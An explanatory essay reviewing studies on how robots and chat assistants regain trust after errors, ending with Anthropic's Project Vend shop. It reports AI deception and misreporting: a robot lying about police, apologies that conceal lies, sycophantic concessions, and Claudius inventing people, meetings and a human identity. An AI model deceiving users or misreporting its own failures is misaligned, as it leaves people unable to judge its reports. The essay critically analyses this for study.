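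The third row is the most relevant to ordinary work. Without a fire, the late message had no detectable advantage over the early one, and people seemed to choose more or less at random. Waiting may therefore help only in emergencies, when people act on whatever cue is in front of them. The researchers also excluded 234 of the 558 participants because they could not correctly say what message the robot had given them. The percentages therefore describe only people who noticed and remembered the apology, and colleagues in a busy chat channel may do neither.

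Robinette and colleagues concluded that a robot should wait to address its mistake until the next time someone has to decide whether to trust it. This is sound advice for getting people to follow a robot, but it would be bad advice for an AI agent that has just emailed the wrong client, because the harm grows while nobody knows about the error. The operator could have the agent report the error immediately and mention it again when a colleague next gives it a similar job, though none of these experiments tested doing both.

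A late message can also work when it is false. In one group, the robot didn't mention its detour and just said "This exit is closer." Significantly more participants followed it, although its exit was about as far away as the marked one. Participants did not try to check the claim.

### Knowing why a machine errs

A true message can also lead people to rely on a machine more than they should. *The role of trust in automation reliance*, by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain and judged whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave a verdict. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but they distrusted it after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, the students trusted it and relied on it more,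 whether or not its reliability justified this.

An explanation of a machine's errors is useful if it lets people tell when the machine is likely to fail. For example, someone who knows that an aid mistakes shadowy bushes for soldiers can overrule it on slides full of bushes. If an explanation doesn't help people tell good verdicts from bad ones, it mainly makes the errors seem less alarming. An agent that says "I sometimes lose track of long documents" is mainly reassuring its colleagues, unless they know how long is too long.

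### A missed explosive or a faster route

The evacuation robot made mistakes because it wasn't competent enough. A machine can also endanger people because it trades off their safety against another goal. Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organization for applied scientific research, have compared these two causes of danger in simulated military missions.

In an earlier study of plain error, *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) showed 64 civilians and 65 military participants first-person videos of a house search. A small drone flew ahead and reported on each floor whether it had detected danger. Halfway through, it gave wrong advice. It then expressed regret and explained the error to half the participants, and made no remark to the rest. Trust recovered significantly more after the apology among the civilians, but the apology made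 no significant difference among the military participants. In a previous experiment, the same group had found that regret and explanation together repaired trust better than the alternatives they tested.

Each participant in the 2022 study searched two houses with two drones, one of which stated how certain it was of its advice. Both soldiers and civilians trusted that drone more. When it was wrong, the civilians also lost less trust in it than in the drone that didn't state its certainty. Unlike an apology, a statement of uncertainty tells people when to be careful before anything goes wrong. The paper attributes the differences between soldiers and civilians to organizational culture. That is plausible, but samples of this size could also differ by chance.

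*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) then varied the reason for the failure. In a computer game, 44 students, nearly all Dutch, each carried out two missions, scouting an area for enemy troops "as thoroughly and quickly as possible" behind a partner who could detect explosives. Half had a four-legged robot as their partner, and half had a human soldier, whom they met beforehand. In each mission, the partner's first piece of advice was good, but shortly after the second, an explosion went off a few meters ahead. It startled the participants but did no harm.

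A little later the partner explained what had happened. In one mission it said that it had failed to advise the participant correctly because "my sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other it said that it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it added that it knew it had exposed the participant to danger. Participants rated its ability, benevolence and integrity on scales from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission. The averages for human and robot partners together were:

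| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed an error, ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all rose significantly, and the last two returned almost to their starting levels. When it said that it had chosen speed, only ability recovered. Integrity did not change, and benevolence fell by another half point. Final benevolence ratings differed by 1.1 points between the two explanations, which is more than a standard deviation.

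Kox and colleagues report effect sizes as eta squared, here the share of the variation in ratings that an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside. The effect size was 0.67 for the changes over the course of a mission and 0.17 for the difference in how the two explanations moved the three ratings over time. An effect of 0.17 is large by the usual conventions, but the researchers warn that 44 people are too few to estimate such a complicated pattern reliably. Participants also found the partner less likable when it had made a choice (0.35).

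It is less clear that either explanation repaired trust in the robot's ability. Ratings of ability rose by about half a point after either explanation, but every group received an explanation, so some of the rise may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. The evidence on benevolence is stronger, because those ratings rose after one explanation and fell after the other.

The wording of the error explanation may have helped too. Kox and colleagues point out that "I failed to advise you correctly" takes responsibility and so works partly as an apology. But the sentence about the sensor also gives listeners something else to blame. In their written answers, some participants distinguished the partner from its sensor, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. People who work with an AI agent could similarly distinguish the agent from the search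 tool or database it uses, and think no worse of the agent after a failure that will certainly happen again.

Whether the partner was human or a robot made no detectable difference (effect size 0.001). Kox and colleagues had expected a difference because earlier research suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. Here, participants seemed to judge both by intention. However, the comparison was weak, with 22 people in each group and partners who were both characters on a screen. On a five-point scale for human-likeness, the human soldier averaged only 2.7 and the robot 2.2.

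The partner that chose speed was following the instructions participants had also received, to be quick as well as thorough, so its choice was not selfish or malicious. Its explanation still left their trust lower, but probably better calibrated, because they had learned that it would put speed ahead of their safety. Kox and colleagues note that the partner revealed this priority only halfway through the mission, after the explosion, and that people may see withholding such information as a form of deception. They expect that a partner that states its priorities at the outset would lose less trust, but they have not yet tested this.

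Participants could not act on these judgments, because they were told to stay close to the partner at all times. They were not significantly less willing to go on another mission with the partner who chose speed. It remains open whether people would refuse to follow a machine they consider competent but indifferent to their safety.

### A robot that lied about the police

If trust is harder to repair after a bad choice than after an error, a machine that has made a bad choice will regain more trust by passing it off as an error. *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) came close to demonstrating this in an experiment on robot deception. Participants drove a simulated car to take a dying friend to the hospital. A robotic assistant warned them that it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival, they read on the screen that there had been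 no police. Each driver then asked the robot why it had given false information, and it gave one of several replies.

In three of the five replies, the robot apologized and admitted deceiving the driver. One of these added nothing else, one was emotional and begged forgiveness, and one explained that the robot had feared reckless driving and thought a lie was the best way to prevent it. In the fourth reply, the robot said it was sorry but did not mention the deception, and in the fifth it did not apologize. None of the replies fully restored trust. The apology that did not mention the lie worked best. Among the replies that admitted the lie, the one that gave a reason worked best.

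The likely explanation is that people assume a machine's false statement is a malfunction unless someone tells them otherwise. A driver who heard only "I am sorry" could suppose that a sensor had mistaken something for a police car and forgive the error, while drivers who heard an admission were asked to forgive a deliberate act. If so, the experiment does not show that people forgive a concealed lie more easily than a confessed one, because many of those who heard the plain apology may not have known that the machine had lied.

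That makes the result a worse guide to design. A vendor who tested several messages and kept the one with the best trust ratings would end up with the reply that conceals the lie, perhaps without anyone intending to deceive. The driver most needs to know whether the false warning was deliberate, and that reply wouldn't tell her. Replacing a faulty sensor makes the warnings as reliable as before, but a robot that gives false warnings whenever it thinks people should slow down will do so again in the next emergency, and she can't tell those warnings from real ones. Similarly, if an AI agent invents data, as a coding agent did in a case described below, and says only "Sorry about the mistake", its colleagues may check for bugs when they should be checking everything it has reported.

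One can defend the original lie because it was meant to keep a frightened driver from killing someone, and people tell each other such lies with a clear conscience. This defense does not apply to the apology, because the car had already arrived and hiding the truth no longer protected anybody on the road.

There is also a practical reason to admit a lie. In Kim and colleagues' hiring experiment, a later finding of guilt generally hurt applicants who had denied the charge more than those who had apologized. An apology that leaves out the lie is not quite a denial, and Rogers and colleagues did not measure what happened if drivers learned the truth later. Still, an agent's logs make later discovery fairly likely. The explanatory reply could reduce the trust an agent loses by admitting a lie, since it did better than the other two admissions.

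Other experiments show a strong temptation to have robots deny or deflect blame, though the evidence is unsettled. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), which had 82 participants, a robot broke a promise to its human opponent in a competitive game and then either apologized or denied it. The apology helped when people attributed the breach to incompetence. Kox and colleagues note that some studies favor denial when a robot's integrity is in question, while another found the opposite. In a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen (2024), a robot that departed from its instructions repaired trust best by blaming outside circumstances and worst by admitting a failure of integrity. Blaming outside circumstances is honest and useful if they were real, but researchers and vendors cannot determine that from a trust rating alone.

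### A robot that says no

A robot may also have a good reason for putting someone else first. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested a robot that declined an order and gave its reason at the same moment. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. They could put out some fires alone and needed the robot for others. Halfway through, a player called the robot to a shared fire and it did not come. It told half the players "I'm busy." It told the other half that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. The robot was helping with an evacuation in both groups, but the players could not see this. After 30 seconds the robot was available again, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

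The game asked players at intervals how much they trusted the robot, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Message | Just before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, which was steep in both groups. The benefit appeared only over the following fires, as the robot went back to helping. By the end, the players who had heard the reason trusted it almost as much as before, and significantly more than the other players did. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal at once and weigh the reason later. A single measurement of trust straight after the message would have shown little effect from the explanation.

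The results were less impressive on a longer questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game. Overall trust fell by 6.4 points among those who heard "I'm busy" and by 5.8 among those who heard the reason. Only the first drop was statistically significant, which Webb and colleagues treat as further evidence for the explanation. But the drops are nearly the same size, so they give little support to the idea that the reason helped. Some individual items do support it, since ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose among players who heard the reason and fell among the others.

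The robot in this game and the partner who chose the faster route both put something ahead of the participant, yet the robot's explanation seems to have helped its perceived integrity and the partner's did not. Several differences could explain this. The robot was rescuing another person and gave its reason as it refused, while the partner was saving time and gave its reason after the explosion. Players also saw the robot help with several more fires before the final rating, whereas Kox and colleagues' participants gave their ratings soon after the explanation. And "I'm busy" is a curt reply to someone facing a fire, so Webb and colleagues may partly have measured a reaction to rudeness.

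The study suggests that an AI agent that declines a task should give the specific reason at once, though people will probably still be annoyed. It does not show whether people would keep giving the agent work, because the players needed the robot for half of the fires whatever they thought of it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that some players might have stopped calling the robot if they had been free to choose.

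## Chat assistants that apologize for wrong answers

Chat assistants built on language models apologize often, and they write a new apology each time, whereas the robots in the earlier experiments spoke a few prepared lines. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) examine the worry that these apologies are "bullshit", because a chatbot may be neither the kind of speaker nor the kind of moral agent that can apologize. People may still react to the words, and four experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how.

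Participants used an assistant themselves in two of the studies. In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) gave 357 people a customer service assistant in a simulated online shop. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with guidance from a chat assistant. Participants in the other two studies read a conversation. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies that a chatbot might give to a fictional user called Alice. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil.

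| Setting | What went wrong | Responses compared | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Assistant misread a request or could not make sense of it | Apology, question, explanation, alternative options, no repair | Trust after the conversation |
| LEGO car | Assistant made mistakes during the build | Admitting them earlier or later, no repair | Trust |
| Alice's chatbot | Wrong reservation time, invented citation, sexist career advice | Bare, explanatory and empathic apologies | Which apology people preferred |
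| AI doctor | Advice contradicted what participants already knew | Blaming the AI or the patient, with facts or with sympathy | Trust at three points |

Only the shop and LEGO experiments included an assistant that did not try to repair trust after a wrong answer, so only they can show whether saying something about the error is better than carrying on.

### Admitting a mistake or carrying on

In the LEGO experiment, people trusted the assistant significantly more when it admitted its mistakes than when it did not. Early admissions tended to work better than late ones, unlike the evacuation robot's apologies, which worked best when people were choosing an exit. Waiting may have had no advantage because someone following building instructions makes a new choice at every step, and a misplaced brick soon has others on top of it.

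In the online shop, an apology, an explanation of the assistant's answer, and a set of alternative options each left people with more trust than no repair did. Asking the customer a question did not help. Konopka and Wiesche also found that repairs the assistant made by itself worked better than repairs that needed the customer's help.

They later ran a similar experiment with 261 people. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* shows the apology, "I apologize for my mistake. You're right," and the question, "Could you please point out where I made an error?" The question asks the customer to diagnose the fault, but a customer whose order has gone wrong may not know how the assistant misread it. The tangram robot described earlier also asked for help, with better results. However, it admitted that something had gone wrong, and its partner could see the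 misplaced piece on the table.

In the illustration, the explanation is a list of words with numbers beside them ("Jeans: +0.78", "Missing: +0.65", "Cap: -0.13"), which apparently show how strongly each word counted toward the assistant's answer, and the alternatives are three buttons to choose from. In this second experiment, these technical repairs and the human-like ones restored people's stated trust about equally, but significantly more people kept using the assistant after the technical repairs.

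A questionnaire alone would not have shown that difference. People may have stayed because the technical repairs made the conversation easier to finish, not because they trusted the assistant more deeply. A button gives a stuck customer an easy way to continue, and a list of weighted words may suggest how to rephrase the request, while "You're right" does neither. An operator would still want people to stay for that reason, provided the assistant then got the order right.

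It also matters who corrects the mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot called Drew gave people false information, and then Drew, a webpage or an expert chatbot corrected it. All three sources corrected people's beliefs equally well, but Drew kept its reputation for trustworthiness and expertise only when it corrected itself. The paper suggests that an outside correction shows that Drew was wrong but not that Drew has changed.

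People could reasonably give a chat assistant some credit for catching its own error, since an assistant that finds one mistake may find others. They should give it less credit if a colleague has just pointed the error out, because the assistant has then shown only that it can accept a correction. Most workplace apologies from chat assistants follow this kind of prompting.

### Bare, explanatory and empathic apologies

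Ashktorab and colleagues based their three types of apology on the philosopher Nick Smith's twelve features of a full apology, which include an accurate record of what happened, acceptance of responsibility, recognition of the harm, appropriate emotions and a commitment to reform. A rote apology has almost none of these features. The paper's example is the recorded apology for the delay that callers hear while on hold. An explanatory apology focuses on how the error happened, while an empathic apology focuses on the harm and the regret.

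Alice's chatbot made three errors. It got the time of a reservation wrong, recommended nursing or teaching when she said she liked solving problems in a team, and cited a journal article that did not exist. Participants saw two of three apologies at a time and chose between them. All three included the same corrected answer. The rote apology added only "I'm sorry". The explanatory apology gave a cause, such as a missed time zone difference. The empathic apology said "I'm so sorry" and described the harm, such as inconvenience or wasted time.

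Overall, participants preferred explanations, then empathy, then the bare apology. This order was clear for the wrong reservation time. For the career advice, they preferred empathy, and the explanation did not do significantly better than the bare apology. In that explanation, the chatbot blamed "historical stereotypes and societal biases that are present in my training set", and some participants thought it was making excuses. For the invented citation, explanations again ranked first, but no differences were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

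Participants were significantly less ready to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented citation than after the wrong reservation time. One called the invented citation "a bizarre and difficult mistake to make." Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that fabrication leaves people wondering whether anything the chatbot says rests on a real source. They also suggest that people have no comparable experience with other humans, because people caught inventing things rarely apologize so readily.

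The explanation may have had no clear advantage here for a simpler reason. The chatbot said it produced answers from patterns in its training data "without realtime verification", and then offered another citation. If the explanation was true, the second citation was as doubtful as the first. None of the three apologies included evidence that the new article existed, which is what a researcher in Alice's position needed most. In the script, she thanked the chatbot without looking up the article.

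The choice also depended on the person. People who enjoyed chatting with a chatbot were more likely to choose the empathic apology, and those who did not were more likely to choose the bare one. People who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behavior tended to choose the explanation. By far the most common reason people gave for choosing a bare apology was that it was short (61 percent). When people rejected an explanation, 19 percent complained that it gave unnecessary information and 12 percent that it made excuses or shifted blame.

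These are preferences between texts, so they don't show that any of the apologies restored trust. The experiment had no version without an apology, which Ashktorab and colleagues think some participants might have preferred.

### Small effects after a large loss

Participants in the AI doctor experiment rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the consultation, after the doubtful advice, and again after the doctor's response. The averages were 5.35, 3.19 and 3.88, so participants regained a little under a third of their lost trust after the response. Every participant saw a response, so there was no comparison group without one, and some of the recovery may have come from reading more of the conversation.

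The choice of response made little difference to trust, which ended at 3.99 when the doctor said it had retrieved inaccurate information and at 3.77 when it said the patient had not given enough information. Whether the doctor offered sympathy or detailed advice made a difference of about the same size, and showing a human-like doctor instead of an ordinary chat window raised trust by about 0.3 points. All three effects were statistically significant, but with 512 participants even a small difference can be. Their effect sizes (eta squared) were 0.008, 0.008 and 0.016, each less than a tenth of the figure for the two explanations in the military game described earlier.

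On this evidence, an operator who chose the better wording could expect to recover about a fifth of a point after losing more than two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were small and suggest that longer, interactive consultations might produce larger ones. That is possible, since participants needed to spend only 35 seconds on the full conversation. But people may also have cared mostly about having received bad medical advice.

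Final ratings varied more across combinations of responses. The highest, 4.38, went to a human-like doctor that expressed sympathy and blamed the patient for the doctor's mistake. The lowest, 3.36, went to a plain chat window that gave detailed advice and also blamed the patient. Each group had only about 64 people, and there was no reliable three-way interaction, so these extremes may be partly due to chance.

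### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) reviews this work. People avoided an algorithmic forecaster more readily than a human one after both made the same errors, even when the algorithm had the better record. One proposed reason is that people expect machines to be perfect, and take a machine's error as a sign that it does not work but attribute a person's error to circumstances.

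In some later experiments, people gave the same advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Han and Ko argue that this preference and the dislike of machine advice found in earlier research occur at different times. People who have not seen a machine fail may expect it to be competent, and that expectation makes its first visible error more damaging.

Their own experiments on financial advice fit this sequence. In the first, with 189 people, initial trust was higher in the algorithmic adviser than in the human one. In the second, 294 people received advice over three rounds, and a single error reduced trust substantially (eta squared 0.141). Explaining the error restored trust, and there was some evidence that trust rose above its starting level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

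Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, propose that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. People are more willing to use an algorithm when they see evidence that it does learn. With chat assistants, the assumption may be partly right, because an apology in one conversation does not retrain the model. The same error can return in a later conversation unless the vendor has changed something or the assistant keeps a record of corrections.

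People also have to notice an error before it can put them off. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which education experts reviewed students' work that had been given a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22 percent further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as an AI's rather than a person's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. An office can therefore trust an assistant too much while its errors go unnoticed, and too little after one becomes widely known.

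### Weight of advice

The 2026 paper *Apologizing artificial intelligence* compared people's reactions to mistakes by an AI and by a human expert. According to a summary of the same title by the company OwnYourAI, participants in two experiments judged images with help from one of these advisers. Some estimated a weight, which has a correct answer, and others rated attractiveness, which does not. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a large error and either said nothing, apologized, or apologized and gave a cause.

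The experiments measured reliance by the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the adviser's that the person moves after hearing the advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses 60 kilograms, the adviser says 80, and she settles on 75. She moved 15 of the 20 kilograms toward the adviser's answer, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the adviser, and 1 means she adopted its answer.

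After the adviser made an error and apologized, the weight of advice fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. If the person in the example had started at 0.75 with both, she would now be at 0.30 with the AI and 0.41 with the human. With her own estimate at 60 kilograms and the advice at 80, she would settle on 66 kilograms if the advice came from the AI and 68.2 if it came from the human. Both advisers lost a good deal of influence, and the AI's additional loss came to about 2 of the 20 kilograms between her estimate and the advice.

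Participants' stated confidence, by contrast, did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human. The weight of advice does not measure whether people were right to change how much they relied on the adviser. If two people's estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best final estimate is halfway between them, a weight of 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half as large as the other person's, the best weight is 0.8. Someone is therefore right to move from 0.8 to 0.5 if an error has shown that the adviser is no more accurate than they are.

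The extra penalty for the AI is harder to justify if both advisers had the same record. The best defense is that a machine's error may be more systematic. Software that misjudges one photograph may misjudge every similar one, while a person who makes the same mistake may have been distracted.

A bare apology from the AI did not significantly repair either reliance or confidence, whereas an apology in the online shop raised trust. The content of the apologies may explain the difference. The AI judging images apologized for an imperfect recommendation, which gave participants no new reason to accept its next estimate. The shop assistant's apology, if it resembled the one in the later experiment, also conceded that the customer was right, which at least showed that the assistant had registered the correction. This explanation is a guess, because the tasks also differed.

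### Whether to blame itself or something else

The image experiments add to conflicting evidence about whether an assistant should blame itself or something else for its mistakes. In the weight task, naming a cause helped restore reliance, and an external cause worked better than an internal one. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for the AI doctor, though the effect was small. Results for other machines are also mixed. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) found that 37 people rated AI agents as more intelligent and likable when the agents sincerely accepted the blame than when they shifted it to others. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* (Kim and Song, 2021), 193 people invested in a simulated stock market on an AI's advice, and which apology worked better depended on whether the AI seemed human-like. In *Human–Robot Interaction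 Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop*, Zhang and colleagues found that accepting blame worked better for a robot's failures of logic.

| Setting | Internal cause | External cause | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doctor | AI retrieved inaccurate information | Patient gave too little information | Internal in a plain chat window, no clear difference for a human-like doctor |
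| AI agents, 37 people | Agent accepted the blame | Agent blamed others | Internal |
| Conversational robot | Robot was "too timid to ask questions" | Question was "phrased too ambiguously" | Internal |
| Estimates from images | Tool did not yet support features of the image | Data given to the AI lacked similar images | External, for weights only |
| Stock market game | The AI itself | The environment | Internal for a human-like AI, external for a machine-like one |
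| Navigation robot (Bai and Chen) | Robot's failure of ability or integrity | Outside circumstances | External |

The type of error doesn't explain why the results disagree. In Kim and colleagues' hiring experiment, the better response depended on the accusation. But an inaccurate weight and inaccurate health advice are both failures of competence, and they produced opposite results. *WSM-Aware HRI* also reports that accepting blame was dependable across several types of robot failure.

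The results may differ partly because the studies used different measures. The AI doctor's patients gave ratings, while the image experiments found that people gave more weight to the AI's estimates when its error was attributed to an external cause. Giving a cause had no significant effect on confidence in those experiments. People may like an assistant that takes responsibility and yet rely more on one whose fault seems to lie elsewhere. To test this, researchers would have to give the same people both measures after the same two messages and see whether the ranking reverses.

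The setting explains some of the results, but not consistently. Naming a cause for the error helped when people estimated weights but not when they scored attractiveness, so a cause may matter more for tasks with a correct answer. But whether a dose of fish oil is safe also has a correct answer, and naming an internal cause worked better there. Human-like appearance doesn't explain the results any better. Kim and Song found that a machine-like AI should blame the environment, but Chen and colleagues found that the plain chat window lost about half a point when it blamed the patient.

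The wording of the messages explains more of the pattern. In three experiments the external message blamed a person, and in two of those it was the person the machine had let down or whoever had asked the question. Accepting blame worked better in all three, except when the doctor looked human. External messages that blamed data or circumstances generally worked better than accepting blame, except with the human-like AI in the stock market game. People who have just received bad advice may resent being told that they caused it. None of these experiments directly compared blaming the machine, the user and a third cause, so this remains a hypothesis.

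Researchers also differ in which causes they classify as internal or external. The study of the AI doctor treated retrieving bad information as an internal cause, while the study of the AI judging images treated a gap in the data as external. Alice's chatbot blamed its training data for the sexist advice, and some participants thought it was trying to shift the blame. The distinction is especially unclear for a language model, because most of its abilities come from training data. Many of Ashktorab and colleagues' participants thought the people who build or use a chatbot were responsible, a possibility that a choice between internal and external causes leaves out.

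OwnYourAI's summary recommends that apologies for errors on objective tasks blame an external cause, and says a deceitful apology might be acceptable in special cases, such as keeping people calm during risky navigation. In ordinary work, following that advice would defeat the purpose of giving a cause, because a colleague who hears a false cause will check the wrong jobs. An operator has good reason to look for the real cause before wording an apology, since an agent's account of its own failure may also be invented, as in the cases of deleted data below.

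### Using the same assistant tomorrow

In the script, the chatbot's correction always worked for Alice, and she thanked it whichever apology it gave. People who work with AI agents often ask for a correction and get a second wrong answer. These experiments provide little evidence about how well an apology works after that second error, but the robot experiments give some reason to expect it to work less well.

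The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis which found that people's preference for human advice depends on whether they are bystanders or must decide whether to follow the advice. Alice's readers were close to bystanders because they were reading about someone else's problem. The LEGO builders were working on a car and the shop's customers had a task to finish, so their reactions are probably a better guide to behavior at work, though the stakes were still low.

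*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) suggests that results conflict partly because experiments differ in how often the machine tries to repair trust, how busy people are and when researchers measure trust. Office work differs from experiments in all three ways. For example, a detailed explanation that interests a paid participant may irritate someone reading her fifth of the day before a noon deadline.

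Participants could also say that they would stop using the chatbot, but an employee whose company has built the assistant into its ticketing system may not be able to. She can check everything it produces, quietly do the work herself, warn colleagues or report the fault, and none of these experiments measured how an apology affects which of these she does. They also didn't track anyone's frustration over weeks. Ashktorab and colleagues asked people whether they would be angry or give up the chatbot after each error, and the combined answers averaged between 3.3 and 3.7 out of 7, but the errors had no consequences for them.

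Daily use may also change what an apology means. Ashktorab and colleagues observe that current chatbots tend to take the blame for anything a user dislikes. In the experiments, every apology followed a real mistake, but at work such an assistant will also apologize for correct answers that somebody has questioned. Suppose a user is right in six of every ten objections, and the assistant apologizes after all ten. After an apology, the chance that the original answer was wrong is still 60 percent, the same as before. She would learn something from the apology only if the assistant sometimes defended a correct answer.

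## An office shop run by an AI that said it was human

In spring 2025, an AI agent told its customers that it was a person and would bring them their orders. Many of the people involved kept dealing with the agent for months. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, had put one of them in charge of a small shop for staff at its San Francisco office. It worked with Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first month or so, and its second report under the same name, *Project Vend* (2025), covers the improved shop that followed. The shop was not an experiment on trust, and neither report measures trust or wellbeing, so the evidence is what the agent did and some anecdotes about how people responded.

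### The shop

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge. It could search the web, change prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging app. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking Andon Labs' employees to restock the shop. The tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit as the owner of a vending machine. They also described it as "a digital agent" that could pay people at Andon Labs for physical work.

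Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a refrigerator where staff could get it free. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up.

Anthropic's staff tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused to sell sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but people easily talked it into discounts. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small block of very dense metal, and others then asked for cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, sold them at a loss and gave one away. Landymore reports in *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* that one day's cube sales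 cut the shop's net worth by 17 percent.

Another employee questioned Claudius's 25 percent discount for Anthropic staff when they made up "99% of your customers." Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Like chat assistants that apologize whenever a user objects, it agreed so readily that people couldn't use its agreement to predict what it would do next.

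### March 31 and April 1

On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services." During the night it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. It then began to write as if it were human.

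Landymore describes what seems to be the same exchange in more detail. Claudius complained to Andon Labs' management about an employee's "concerning behavior" and "unprofessional language and tone," and claimed to have also complained higher up. A co-founder replied, "you have hallucinated the phone call if im honest with you," and said the company had no main office. Claudius insisted it had been to the main office, at Evergreen Terrace.

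On the morning of April 1, Claudius said that it would deliver products "in person," wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes later described a meeting at which security staff told it that, as an April Fool's joke, someone had modified it to believe it was a real person. The meeting never happened, and nobody had modified Claudius as a joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

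Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how it ended. The setup was partly deceptive, since Claudius's instructions described its Slack messages as email. The instructions also gave it a name, a business and a "home office," which may have made the model more likely to play a human, but this is a guess.

Some retellings have made the episode longer and more dramatic. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months*, Claudius spent two days claiming to be human. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, gives 36 hours and mentions a shirt instead of the blazer. The host explained that a Claude model had written the introduction. The whole episode, from noon on March 31 to the end of April 1, lasted at most 36 hours, and the claims to be human began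 partway through it. Particle News describes Claudius "flooding security with panicked messages," but the email tool didn't send real emails, and nothing shows that security staff received any messages.

Another popular story, that the shopkeeper contacted the FBI, comes from a computer simulation of a vending business. Andon Labs' founders explain in Latent Space's *Reality* that a model in the simulation tried to close its business, was still charged $2 a day, and reported the charge as cybercrime.

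### Who had reason to laugh

Anthropic calls the employees who heard the April Fool story "baffled," and reports little else about their feelings that day. Staff kept using the shop, and Anthropic later opened branches in New York and London, partly because employees there felt left out. The episode evidently didn't drive customers away, but this doesn't mean they trusted Claudius. In the maze experiment described earlier, some people chose a bad robot guide again out of curiosity. Claudius's customers may have returned for the same reason, since ordering a snack carried about as little risk.

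Amusement is easier to document. Anthropic writes that the employees who tricked the shop in its second phase "were having fun," and Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they choose projects by asking what would be fun. It was easy to be amused, because a mistake usually cost a customer a few dollars at most and the shop bore most of the losses. The customers also knew that the shop was an experiment, and they worked for a company that builds language models, so they knew that such models make things up. People who work with an agent inside a team are less protected from its mistakes, which end up in their own work.

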